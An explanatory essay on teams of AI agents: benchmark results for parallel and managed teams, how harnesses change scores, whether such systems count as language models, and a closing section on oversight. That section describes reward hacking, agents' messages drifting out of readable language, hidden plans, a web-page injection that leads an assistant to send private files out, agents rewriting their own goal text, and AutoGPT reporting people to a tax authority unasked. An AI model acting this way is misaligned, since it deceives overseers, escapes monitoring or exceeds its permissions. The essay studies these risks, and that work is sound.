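Longer tasks can give a different result. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 12 tasks, such as speeding up code for graphics chips, completing formal proofs and locating the source of groundwater contamination. Agents worked for 12 hours on each task except one, which lasted six. On most tasks they could submit a solution, see its score and try again.

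The researchers measured the budget in agents, each running for the same time. They compared three ways of organizing 100 agents: 100 separate agents, ten teams of ten, and one team of 100. They scored each arrangement by its best solution. Team members had their own contexts and shared a forum where they could post results. The teams had no manager or assigned roles. All the agents ran on Qwen3.8-27B.

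Ten teams of ten beat 100 separate agents on 10 of the 12 tasks. These are six of the results, each on its task's own scale:

| Task | Best of 100 separate agents | Best of ten teams of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proofs (Carleson) | 19.0 | 54.8 |
| Groundwater source | 89.3 | 109.0 |
| Classifying nodes in a graph | 81.5 | 95.1 |
| Graphics-chip code (KDA) | 11.83 | 16.54 |
| Active learning | 0.560 | 0.550 |
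| Graphics-chip code (Kimi-Linear) | 2.36 | 2.16 |

The average gain over all 12 tasks was 27%, but it would be about 12% without the formal proofs.

Ten teams of ten also beat one team of 100 by 8% to 30% on the four tasks where Wang and colleagues tried a team of that size. This evidence is weaker because they ran the large team only once or twice per task. The forum may also have limited the large team's performance, since its index showed members of large teams only the newest and unread posts. Ten is not always the best team size. On the graph task, two teams of 50 reached the maximum score of 100.

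### Average and spread

Wang and colleagues explain these results with a simple statistical model. Suppose the scores of single attempts follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The expected best of N attempts is

μ + σ × a(N)

Here a(N) is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard bell curve. It is 0 for one attempt, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for 100, and for large N it grows roughly as √(2 ln N). A budget of B agents in teams of k pays for B/k attempts, so the expected best becomes

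μₖ + σₖ × a(B/k)

On the graph task, one agent averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8, and a team of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5. For 100 agents, the model predicts:

- 100 separate agents: 52.1 + 2.51 × 11.8 ≈ 81.7 (measured: 81.5)
- ten teams of ten: 79.0 + 1.54 × 8.5 ≈ 92.1 (measured: 95.1)

Separate agents gain the most from luck but have a low average score. One team of 100 gains nothing from luck, because a(1) is 0 and its expected score is therefore its mean. To make up for this, the mean would have to keep rising with team size, but it fell between 64 and 100 agents on all four tasks, perhaps because members of a large team copy each other and settle on one solution too early.

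If teams and single agents have the same spread of results, a team of ten needs a mean only about one standard deviation higher than a single agent's to win with a budget of 100, and 0.73 standard deviations higher with a budget of 1,000. The advantage a team needs shrinks as the budget grows because going from 100 to 1,000 separate attempts adds little.

The model correctly predicted which side would win on 9 of the 12 tasks, but it was often wrong about the margin. For the KDA chip code, it predicted a gain of 0.8%, but the measured gain was 39.8%. Separate agents' scores clustered just below 12, whereas a bell curve has no such ceiling and predicts that a few of 100 attempts will score much higher.

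The same formula helps with other choices, such as whether to let an agent work longer. On the graph task, doubling an agent's time from six to 12 hours raised its average from 52.0 to 52.7. Two agents working together for six hours used the same total agent time and averaged 57.4. The better of two agents working separately for six hours averaged 57.6, so the pair's gain came from having a second attempt, not from sharing.

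Teams also helped less when the model was stronger, because a team has less to add when one agent already does well. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, teams won clearly on only two or three of eight tasks. On the formal proofs, where Qwen's teams had gained most, separate DeepSeek agents scored about one point higher than DeepSeek teams.

### What a manager changed

On three of the tasks, Wang and colleagues replaced the forum with an orchestrator that managed the team, so the workers could no longer see each other's results. At every budget, these managed teams did worse than both flat teams and separate agents. On the groundwater task, the best of ten managed teams scored 68.4, while the average flat team scored 76.5. The workers had to wait for the orchestrator, and a discovery could reach another worker only if the orchestrator passed it on.

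This doesn't show that orchestrators are generally a bad idea. The Kimi team measured gains from an orchestrator, but it had trained that orchestrator to delegate and tested it largely on broad searches, which divide into separate parts. Wang and colleagues did no such training, and their tasks mostly involve improving one solution over many attempts. Such work benefits when every agent can immediately see the best solution so far.

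### Building on checked discoveries

Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, published by researchers at Microsoft and Berkeley on 17 September, offer an explanation of why sharing helps. Suppose a task needs two discoveries, and two agents would need these times to make them:

| | First discovery | Second discovery | Total alone |
|---|---|---|---|
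| Agent A | 1 hour | 5 hours | 6 hours |
| Agent B | 6 hours | 2 hours | 8 hours |

Working separately, the faster agent finishes after 6 hours. If they share each discovery at once, A makes the first after 1 hour and B the second 2 hours later, for a total of 3. In general, with Xᵢⱼ as the time agent i needs for discovery j:

T_separate = minᵢ Σⱼ Xᵢⱼ

T_team = Σⱼ minᵢ Xᵢⱼ

The team never takes longer, and its advantage tends to grow with the number of discoveries. This assumes that agents can share discoveries without overhead, recognise which ones are real, and keep trying different approaches afterwards. If all the agents copy the same approach, they search like a single agent.

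In one such relay, three agents using Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to write a program that packs irregular pieces into a small rectangle. The first proposed placing each piece where it touches the most occupied squares, but its program was slow. The second rebuilt the idea from the first agent's message and made a more thorough search run fast enough. The third added a bonus for touching the walls. The final program scored 0.945, the best of 20 team runs, while the best of 60 agents working alone scored 0.883. Both groups used the same total number of agent-hours.

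Park and colleagues also tested Sonnet 4.6 on ARC-AGI-3, a set of 25 public games whose rules the player has to discover. Teams of five solved 8.0% of the games on average, and the best of five separate agents solved 2.2%. The teams wrote nearly twice as many tokens, but matching their success rate would have taken 33 separate agents and 4.9 times the teams' tokens.

The game LP85 is the closest example of a task that teams can finish but a single agent cannot. None of 64 single agents finished it, while teams of five finished in 65% of their 20 attempts. Zero successes in 64 attempts is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 4.6%, at 95% confidence. Even at that rate, at least one of five separate agents would succeed only about 21% of the time. A single agent with five times the usual number of moves didn't finish either. However, these results apply only to the model and budgets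 tested, and newer models such as GPT-6 Astra now do well on the benchmark.

When Park and colleagues instead divided one agent's moves among five agents, the team did worse than the single agent on both games they tried. Each agent needs enough budget to discover something before it has anything to share. They ran these equal-budget tests only on games where communication was already known to help, so the results don't show how often communication would help.

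Whether delegation helps also depends on how well agents can check partial solutions. In Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, the official grader runs only after the agents have finished. Teams of two solved 60.7% of the tasks, while at least one of two agents working separately solved 62.4%. Without a reliable score along the way, agents may not know which partial solution to adopt.

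These conditions help explain why the two main comparisons reached different results. An ALFWorld task takes about 18 steps and is scored only as a success or failure, so a team has few discoveries to share and no score to judge them by. Most of the 12 long tasks allow hours of work with repeated scoring. Teams gained 9% on one of the two tasks without a judge during the run and lost 2% on the other. The models also differ in size and training. The explanation fits the results, but nobody has tested it as a whole by varying the task, the training and the scoring separately in one experiment.

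### Paying more for better software

A team that costs more can still be worthwhile if the better result is valuable enough. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza and colleagues, 2026) tested teams on ProgramBench, a set of 200 tasks in which an agent has to rebuild a program without its source code, but can run the program and read its documentation. A lead agent divided the work among several workers, all running GPT-5.6 Sol. Teams scored higher than one agent but cost three to seven times as much. They also took 1.4 to 3.8 times as long, even though the workers ran in parallel.

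The researchers deliberately didn't match budgets. They measured the reward gained for each extra dollar:

η = (R_team − R_solo) / (C_team − C_solo)

Using workers only for planning gave an average score of 3.8 points per $100 spent, while no other use of them gave more than 2.4. The workers tried out the original program in parallel and reported how it behaved, and the lead then wrote and tested the code. Teams that used workers only for planning scored the same as a team that used them at every stage, at half the cost.

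A cheaper model could also do the planning. A Sol lead with planners running the smaller model Luna kept 47.5% of the full team's gain for 13.9% of its extra cost. When Luna workers wrote the code instead, the score fell below that of Sol working alone. On Commit0, however, where the agents start with a file layout and unfinished functions, Samway and colleagues found that workers helped most when they wrote code.

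This evidence doesn't show that a team is the best use of the extra money. Several separate attempts by one agent, at three to seven times the price of a single attempt, might have gained as much, at least where tests could identify the best one.

Cursor, a company that sells a coding tool built on such agents, had more success with cheap workers. Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* describes an experiment in which agents rebuilt the database SQLite in the programming language Rust. Planners divided the project and made the design decisions, and workers wrote the code. The agents had SQLite's 835-page manual but no source code, tests or internet access. Four combinations of models scored between 73% and 85% on a hidden test suite after four hours, and all later reached 100%.

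The costs differed far more than the scores. Using GPT-5.5 for everything cost $10,565, including $9,373 for the workers. With Claude Opus 4.8 as planner and the cheaper Composer 2.5 as worker, the project cost $1,339, including $411 for the workers. Fable 5, a more expensive planner, used fewer tokens itself, but its workers used several times as many, and the total was substantially higher. The cheaper worker may have been good enough here because the manual and the planners left fewer decisions open than ProgramBench does.

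Coordinating agents can add a lot of work. In an older version of Cursor's system, agents using Grok 4.5 made 68,000 changes to the code in two hours and ran into more than 70,000 conflicts. The new version had fewer than 1,000 conflicts in four hours, after Cursor added rules for sharing design decisions and a separate agent to resolve them. Both systems are Cursor's own, and Lin graded the runs by single agents only informally. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how to run a team efficiently than about whether to use one.

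### The same result sooner

Speed is the easiest benefit to get from delegation, but it usually raises the total cost. Ilin and Richtárik (2026), in *Local Work, Global Progress*, divided a robot-routing problem among six agents, each responsible for a few robots. In the median case, the team finished its search about twice as fast as one agent. They compare the team to a construction crew, which costs more in total than a single builder but finishes sooner. The team's search took about 30% less time when a coordinator tested which of the agents' proposals worked together, instead of accepting only those that could never interfere.

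Economists describe this trade-off with a parameter λ, which they call the "stepping on toes" parameter. If N agents work at once:

speed = N^λ

total work = N / N^λ = N^(1 − λ)

At λ = 1, ten agents are ten times as fast as one agent and do no more work in total. At λ = 0, they are no faster than one. According to Understanding AI, Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, estimates that λ is between 0.5 and 0.7 for teams of GPT-5.6 Sol agents, which is similar to economists' estimates for human teams.

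Take 100 agents and λ = 0.6. They are 100^0.6 ≈ 16 times as fast as one agent, so each works for about a sixteenth of the time. Together they do 100/16 ≈ 6 times as much work. The range of Ord's estimate makes a large difference for big teams:

| Agents | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.6 | λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2× speed, 3.2× work | 4.0× speed, 2.5× work | 5.0× speed, 2.0× work |
| 100 | 10× speed, 10× work | 16× speed, 6.3× work | 25× speed, 4.0× work |
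| 10,000 | 100× speed, 100× work | 251× speed, 40× work | 631× speed, 16× work |

At λ = 0.6, each doubling of the team makes it about 1.5 times as fast and raises the total work by about a third. In the robot-routing result, six agents were twice as fast as one, which corresponds to a λ of only about 0.39. λ depends on the task and on how well the agents coordinate, so better training could raise it. The formula assumes that one agent would eventually finish, so it does not apply to tasks that only a team can solve.

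Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5 show a similar pattern. Understanding AI reports that, in the model's system card, going from one agent to ten gave the largest improvement, and larger teams added much less. With a two-hour limit, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller teams caught up when they had more time, so the extra agents mostly made the work faster.

### Ten thousand agents on Navier–Stokes

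In the most prominent case of a very large team, about 10,000 OpenAI agents found a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026), the run took 88 hours. That is about 880,000 agent-hours, or roughly a century of work by one agent.

If Ord's formula held at this scale with λ = 0.6, one agent would have needed about 2.5 years. Values of λ between 0.5 and 0.7 give a range of one to six years. A team of 1,000 would have taken about 15 days and used 40% as many agent-hours as the actual run. Noam Brown of OpenAI has said that 1,000 agents might have done nearly as well, but the company had not tested this because such runs are expensive.

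Brown thinks the underlying model deserves most of the credit, but using many agents could still have made the work much faster. A single copy of the model might have succeeded after a few years, while a weaker model might have failed with any number of agents. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

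The result shows that a team of 10,000 agents can finish a hard research problem in days. Without a run by a single agent or a smaller team, nobody can measure how much the size of the team helped or tell whether the problem needed so many agents.

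## Whether the result is still a language model

People usually credit a result like the Navier–Stokes proof to a model, although thousands of runs and the programs that passed messages between them produced it. Whether such an arrangement is a language model depends on the definition, which people often leave unstated. They may define a language model by the network's structure, its training, its inputs and outputs, the part that training changes, or the part that a test measures.

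### Routing inside the network

A mixture-of-experts network also divides work among several parts, but within a single forward pass. Some of its layers contain many blocks of weights, called experts, and a small set of weights, called a router, that scores the experts for each token. The network runs only the few experts with the highest scores and adds up their outputs in proportion to their scores. Qwen3-235B, for example, uses about 22 billion of its 235 billion weights for any one token.

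The experts are not agents, because they have no contexts of their own and output only lists of numbers, not text. No outside program has to read a request and act on it. Backpropagation can train the router together with the experts, because the router's scores multiply the experts' outputs and the loss therefore has derivatives with respect to those scores.

The primer *Recursive Transformers* distinguishes recursion inside a network from recursion outside it. A looped transformer runs the same layers several times before it produces a token. In a recursive language model, the network is unchanged, and a program outside it calls the model again.

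### Five criteria, six systems

Under the strictest criterion, only the network itself counts as the language model. Trott, in *Language models vs. "LLM-equipped software tools"*, defines a "vanilla" language model as the parts that split text into tokens, pass them through the weights and derive predictions. A mixture-of-experts network fits this definition, but a chatbot with a calculator doesn't, because the calculator isn't one of those parts. The recursive system that used GPT-5 contained two different networks, since GPT-5-mini answered the sub-calls.

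A definition based on the training objective excludes more systems. Trott quotes the computational linguist Tal Linzen, who suggested reserving the term "language model" for models trained only with self-supervision, which means learning to predict parts of a text from the rest of it. Under that definition, the networks in today's chatbots would not qualify even without tools, because developers also train them with rewards. Toolformer's network would qualify because it was trained only on next-token prediction. But Linzen adds that a model combined with a Python interpreter is no longer a language model, so Toolformer would not qualify with its tools switched on.

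Judging by text in and text out is far more generous, and nearly everything in this table passes:

| System | All in one network? | Trained only to predict text? | Text in, text out? | What training changes | What a test measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture-of-experts network | Yes | Yes, after pretraining alone | Yes | Experts and router | The network |
| Chatbot with a calculator | No | Sometimes (Toolformer) | Yes | The network | Network and calculator |
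| Model with search | No | Sometimes (Toolformer) | Yes | The network | Network, search engine and the pages it returns |
| Recursive language model | No | No | Yes | The root, if anything | One or more networks and the REPL |
| Orchestrator with frozen copies | No | No | Yes | The orchestrator | Orchestrator, sub-agents and their tools |
| Flat team of ten | No | No | Only if something picks one answer | Often nothing | Ten runs, their forum and the choice of answer |

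The training entries describe the examples in earlier sections, and other developers could train similar systems differently. By most of these criteria, a system with tools or sub-agents contains a language model but isn't one. It does meet the interface criterion because it takes in text and returns text, but so does a website's search box.

### The case for yes

Connecting a language model to a calculator doesn't change the model's weights, and the network still samples each of its own tokens in the same way. Zhang and colleagues describe their recursive system as an abstracted "language model" without limits on its context. They compare it to reasoning models, which write long hidden working before they answer. Most people call those language models, although the user sees only the answer.

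Probability theory offers some support too. In the broad mathematical sense, a language model is anything that assigns probabilities to strings of text. A plain model's probability of giving the answer y to the prompt x is the product of its probabilities for the tokens of y. A system with tools also has some probability of returning y, found by adding up every trajectory τ that ends in that answer:

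P(y | x) = Σ P(τ | x)

So the system is still a language model, but the probability of a given answer is easy to compute only for a plain model. That probability is a product, and one pass over the answer gives every factor. For the system, it is a sum over all the sequences of calls that could lead to the answer, which has far too many terms to compute. This matters in practice because the pretraining loss is calculated from that probability. A reasoning model has the same difficulty, since many chains of hidden reasoning can lead to one answer.

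The argument from sampling covers only the text that the network writes, which weakens it. When a recursive language model returns a long list from a variable, ordinary code may have assembled the list, so the network may never have sampled most of the text that the user receives. Zhang and colleagues also call their system "an inference-time scaffold", which treats the language model as one part of the system.

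### Replacing a tool

A system's answers can depend on its tools as well as its network's weights. Suppose someone leaves the weights unchanged but replaces the calculator with one that adds when it should multiply. Given 123,456 × 789,012, the calculator returns 912,468. The network may copy this into its answer, although a strong model might detect that the number is much too small. It would be less likely to detect a broken thermometer that always returns 25.

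*OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* (Laurente-Ticong) describes a real test of this kind, run by the robotics company Robocurve. OpenAI's Astra model controlled robotic arms that had to stand three bottles upright. With the original control software, it succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts. With new tools that let it adjust the arms' speed and send several commands from a single response, the same model succeeded in all 10. The median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4, and the average cost of running the model fell from $164.34 to $12.72 per attempt. Ten attempts is a small sample, but chance would produce a gap this large only about 3% of the time.

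The test has a weakness, because a plain model's text also depends on its sampler, which is outside the weights. The text changes if a developer sets the sampler to always take the most likely token. But the sampler only chooses among tokens using probabilities the network has already computed, whereas a calculator or a search engine supplies content of its own. A mixture-of-experts network has no outside part that supplies content. Its experts are part of its weights, so replacing one means changing the weights.

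Some programmers would drop the question and call the whole system a program that uses a model, just as a text editor is a program that uses the operating system to open and save files. This description fits a script that sends invoices to a model one at a time and adds up the totals, because the script determines almost everything that happens. It fits a recursive language model less well, because the fixed part of that program is about nine lines long and the model writes the code that divides the task.

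### Claims about ability

Trott draws the distinction for a practical reason. Someone who wants an arithmetic tutor needs to know whether a reported score came from the model alone or from the model with a calculator. If the model used a calculator, the claim that language models can do arithmetic is underspecified, and it misleads a buyer who then expects the same accuracy without the calculator. Trott suggests calling the combined systems "LLM-equipped software tools" and doesn't mean the name as a criticism.

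Scientific claims depend on the distinction too. Psychologists disagree about how much of people's ability to understand what others believe comes from exposure to language. If a network trained only on text passes tests of this ability, that supports the view that language is enough, but the evidence is much weaker if the network passes only with a separate memory system attached.

Deciding where the combined system ends is harder. If a model can search the web, the whole web might count as part of the system. Trott compares this to a thought experiment by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, in which Otto, who has a poor memory, looks up a museum's address in a notebook he always carries. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook is part of his mind. Trott suggests drawing the system's boundary around a particular operation so that it doesn't grow without limit. For a web search,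 the system would include the model, its calls and at least the pages it opened. Because those pages can change, testing a search model again a month later may mean testing a slightly different system.

### One model, 70.3% and 100%

A model cannot play the games in ARC-AGI-3 on its own. A program has to show it each new screen, carry out its move and decide what it can still read on the next turn. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, uses two such programs. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, quotes its results for OpenAI's newest models, here with the cost of each run:

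| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% ($24,200) | 100.0% ($4,100) |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 54.9% ($5,500) | 98.2% ($1,500) |

The adapter changes what the model can remember. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it selects. The adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations. It doesn't supply a calculator or a search engine. Under ARC Prize's testing policy, code execution and web search stay off unless the published settings specify otherwise.

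OpenAI had found out in July how much this kind of memory matters, when its GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score to the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. Keeping the reasoning and compacting the history raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth as many output tokens.

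The choice of harness can also change what a test seems to show about a model. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra, an earlier version, at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the adapter, extra reasoning effort makes almost no difference to the scores, partly because they have little room to rise. Someone who saw only the standard results would conclude that these games take a lot of reasoning per move.

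Both of GPT-6.2 Astra's scores depend on more than the network. The 70.3% is better for comparing companies' models under the same conditions, while the 100% is more useful to someone who plans to use the model with the memory features its developer built for it.

A score quoted without its harness can mislead. The opening summary of OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the model's ARC-AGI-3 score as 99.9% without mentioning the adapter. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists GPT-5.6's 7.78%, from the standard harness, in the same column as GPT-6 Astra's 99.95%, from the adapter. Those scores are 92 points apart, but GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, so the like-for-like gain over two months was about 55 points.

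The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, by contrast gives the harness too much credit. GPT-5.6 Sol had the same two memory features in OpenAI's experiment and still scored only 38.3%, although the public games are somewhat harder than the unpublished ones used for the official scores. Reaching 99.9% took both a stronger model and a suitable harness.

ARC Prize allows general-purpose settings that are open to all of a provider's customers, but not harnesses that are made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, according to its co-founder François Chollet, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. The Decoder also reported an earlier test that shows the problem with such harnesses. With a hand-crafted harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game that the harness's builders knew and 0% on an unfamiliar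 one. Much of the skill in the first game must have come from the people who wrote the harness. By contrast, when memory settings help on games they weren't designed for, the model still has to work out the rules.

### Weights trained for a harness

The standard harness also differed from the setup in which GPT-5.6 Sol was trained. OpenAI trains its models with earlier reasoning kept in the conversation and long histories summarised, and runs them the same way in ChatGPT and Codex. Training can make a model depend even more heavily on a particular setup. The small Qwen model that Hao and colleagues trained on one tool-call format scored zero on tools that required another.

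Training gives some reason to count the harness as part of the model. The tools' outputs helped determine the weight updates, so the weights have adapted to those tools. For example, a network trained with one search engine may have learned to word its queries in the way that engine handles best, which would make it less useful with another.

But the updates change only the network. A developer can still run it without the harness, even if it does badly, and can replace the calculator with a faster one without retraining, as long as the format stays the same. The weights depend more on the kind of harness than on a particular program. Training with tools therefore changes which tests are fair more than it changes what the model is. A model may score low in a harness it wasn't trained with because of the mismatch, and a high score in its training harness may not carry over to another product.

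### Organisation moves into the model

Training can also move work from the harness into the network. Handwritten rules like those in Claude Research once determined how a team of agents was organised. Ethan Mollick, who teaches management, expected people to keep designing such teams much as they design companies. In autumn 2026, he wrote in the newsletter One Useful Thing that his expectation had been wrong, because the models had learned to organise the work themselves.

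In one example, Mollick asked Codex, running GPT-6 Astra in a mode that allows delegation, for newsletter post ideas, and it started three agents. When Mollick described three teams in a few sentences, for brainstorming, research and reader reactions, it started thirteen. OpenAI gave the Navier–Stokes run little more structure. It set the goals, divided the agents into a few groups and redirected them once, while Codex passed the best ideas between groups. The agents exchanged about 2.7 million messages and worked out the rest of the coordination within their groups.

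Models can also write some of their own tools. When ARC Prize gave GPT-6 Astra a place to run code, the model wrote a separate set of programs for each game. For a maze with guards, it started with a program for finding routes, then added others for combat and predicting patrols. ARC Prize treats the results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, even though the model wrote the tools.

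As more of these decisions come from the weights, less of the system's behaviour depends on what a programmer wrote in advance. The model would probably produce similar plans in a different harness that offered the same basic functions. But a program outside the network still has to start the agents and deliver their messages.

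## Whether delegation makes a system easier to inspect and keep safe

The programs that start agents and deliver their messages can also save those messages, so people can later read much of the communication within the system, which they can't do with a network's weights. In 2023, some researchers concluded that agents built from language models would be safer than other kinds of advanced AI. Developers have since changed how they train such agents, and parts of the researchers' argument no longer hold.

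### The argument from 2023

The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini wrote about language agents, programs that store an agent's goals, beliefs and plans as ordinary sentences and call a language model to decide what to do next. In Smallville, a simulated town populated by language agents, a resident named Sam Moore started one day with the goal of running in a local election. The program saved Sam's observations as text and gave the important ones to the model, which wrote a plan for the day. Because the plan was also stored as text, anyone could read it to see what Sam intended to do.

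Older agents learned from numerical rewards, which are easy to get wrong. Researchers tried to teach an agent to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one by rewarding it for the height of the red brick's underside, but the agent flipped the red brick over instead. People can tell a language agent to put the red brick on the blue one, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expected the model's common sense to rule out flipping it.

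Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made a related argument that year, with more emphasis on how such systems divide their work. Each call to the model does a job that a person can understand and returns a result they can read. The model applies its sense of what people would accept at every step, so it should avoid unacceptable sub-plans. And if combining calls makes a system more capable, developers can reach a given level of ability with weaker models. Christiano thought hidden deception was less likely in such a system than in a large model trained end to end (as a whole, on its final results).

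Together, these arguments rest on four premises:

- People state the system's goal in words instead of encoding it in a reward.
- People can read the plans and messages, which mean what they appear to mean.
- Each part does a bounded job.
- Much of the system's ability comes from combining parts, not from end-to-end training.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini illustrated the possible benefit with an earlier estimate by Joe Carlsmith. It gives the chance that people lose control of artificial general intelligence, with catastrophic results, if someone builds it. The estimate multiplies four probabilities, and they recalculated it with large and with smaller reductions:

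| Step | Carlsmith | Large reductions | Smaller reductions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe systems are much harder to build than similar unsafe ones | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| Some systems meet inputs that lead them to seek power | 0.65 | 0.325 | 0.49 |
| This grows until humanity permanently loses power | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| All four | about 10% | 0.05% | 1.9% |

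In the third column, they divided three of the probabilities by 10, 2 and 10, which makes the result 200 times smaller. They chose these factors to put numbers on phrases such as "very substantial". The table therefore shows what would follow if the premises held, but it is not evidence for them.

### What the model was supposed not to know

A very advanced model might have goals of its own. If an agent asked it to plan a Valentine's Day party, it could write a plan that secretly served those goals. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini gave two reasons not to worry much about this. First, nobody tells the model that its text drives an agent, so it lacks the information to predict how its answers would steer the agent. Second, its weights stay fixed while the agent runs, so it would have to store any long-term scheme in the agent's memory file, where people could find it.

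Critics doubted both points at the time. If a prompt contains a goal, a list of failed attempts and several paragraphs in the model's own style, a capable model can easily guess that a program is calling it in a loop. It might not need to store a plan either, because the same weights could produce the same plan again from a similar prompt.

The first reason no longer applies. Harnesses now tell the model which tools it has, and developers train models on whole trajectories, so the models learn which requests lead to success. Kimi's orchestrator could not have learned to delegate without information about its tools for starting sub-agents.

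The weights still normally stay fixed while an agent works, but this offers less protection than it seemed to in 2023. Training on thousands of trajectories can give a model a habit that is already in its weights before a task begins and may never appear in the agent's memory file.

### Rewards behind the words

Users still give agents their goals in words, but training again uses numerical rewards. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini described a boat-racing game in which an agent earned points for hitting targets along the course. Instead of finishing the race, it circled in a lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly. Kimi's reward for starting sub-agents could similarly have led it to delegate needlessly. Even when an instruction such as "win the race" is clear, a model's response depends partly on the behavior it was rewarded for in training.

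Evidence for the premise about combining parts is mixed. Christiano expected end-to-end training to make little difference to what agents could do. Critics expected developers to rely on it increasingly and thought the resulting agents would be hard to audit. In the ReTool experiment, rewarding a model for final answers made a large difference to its score on competition mathematics. Combining calls has also helped, for example when recursive language models work on very long inputs. But Noam Brown gave most of the credit for the Navier–Stokes proof to the model itself, so composition does not seem to have made a weak model strong in that case.

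Christiano's argument was about building better programs around the model, not training the model end to end. It may still hold for systems that rely on such programs alone, but the leading agents now also depend on end-to-end training.

### Messages that people can read

One person spending ten seconds on each message would need 7,500 hours, or about three and a half years of full-time work, to read the 2.7 million messages from OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run. Other models would have to do most of the reading. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini foresaw this and suggested that less capable AI systems could look for dangerous plans. People would then depend on those systems' judgement as well as on the text.

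A message can also mean something different to a model than to a person. *Scaffolded LLMs*, an essay from 2023, gives the example of glitch tokens, odd strings that made some GPT-3 models behave in ways nobody could have guessed from the text. Ordinary language can be ambiguous too. In one reported case, a user asked AutoGPT, an early agent, to find people advertising tax-avoidance schemes, and after finding them it tried to report them to the UK tax authority.

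Training can make messages between agents harder to read. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) describes an experiment with agents that had learned to communicate in human language. When the researchers then rewarded them only for success at a task, the agents' messages drifted away from ordinary language, though the agents could still use them. Preventing this took extra constraints on grammar and meaning.

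This risk probably depends on which agents are learning. Kimi's orchestrator wrote to frozen sub-agents, which could not have learned a private code. In SELFCEST, the main run and its clones learned together from the same reward, which did not require their messages to stay readable. LEAD-RL also trained both sides, but its judge read every report, which may have discouraged drift away from readable language as a side effect.

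Some researchers have agents exchange numbers instead of text. *Beyond tokens* (2026) surveys systems in which one model passes its internal state directly to another. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 entries carries at most about 17 bits (log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6). A list of 4,096 internal numbers with 16 bits each can hold 65,536 bits, nearly 4,000 times as many, but people need special tools to interpret it. According to the survey, researchers favour text for final answers and justifications, but numbers for exchanges between agents. The 2023 argument was based on people inspecting those exchanges. The commercial products described earlier still use text between agents.

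Frontier models also increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, so even a complete set of messages may not show how an agent reached its decision. Tool calls are harder to hide because a harness can run only requests it can parse, so it can record every call and result regardless of what the agents' messages mean. This record shows what the system did through its tools, but it doesn't always show why the system did it.

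### Keeping each part within bounds

In a newer version of the argument, *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues propose building systems from agents with deliberate limits on their abilities, access and resources. Developers would specify what each agent accepts, what it returns and which tools it may use. This version does not depend on gaps in the model's knowledge.

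An office assistant that can read private files, open untrusted web pages and send messages outside the company could follow an instruction on a web page to send the files to a stranger. If three separate agents each have one of these abilities, none of them can do this alone. But the protection depends on what the agents pass to each other. If one agent forwards the instruction and the others act on it, the files still leave the company.

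Many current systems limit a sub-agent's access but not its skills. Kimi's sub-agents, for instance, run on a general-purpose model, so even one assigned only to read a single file has all of that model's skills.

Hyland and colleagues acknowledge that some tasks need broad ability, and that developers cannot always separate useful skills, such as planning, from dangerous uses of them. An orchestrator with all the information and tools would also recreate the single powerful agent they want to avoid. They suggest giving orchestrators narrow duties, having several of them check each other, and referring critical decisions to people. They also accept that a group of simple agents may be harder to predict than one model. They think this trade-off is worthwhile because societies have long experience of governing groups and much less of steering large networks.

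Strict limits on communication can make a team perform worse. In the experiments on long tasks, workers that could communicate only through a manager did worse than workers that shared a forum.

A modular system may also be easier for its own agents to tamper with. *Scaffolded LLMs* points out that if a system keeps its goals and instructions as text, an agent that can edit that text can change its own behaviour by rewriting a sentence. Changing a habit stored in its weights would be much harder.

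### A rule that no sub-agent saw

Suppose a company asks an orchestrator to report on a staff survey. One department has 11 employees, who rated their jobs from 0 to 10. Ten have worked there for over a year, and one joined last month. The company's handbook forbids reports that reveal an individual's rating, but none of the agents has read it.

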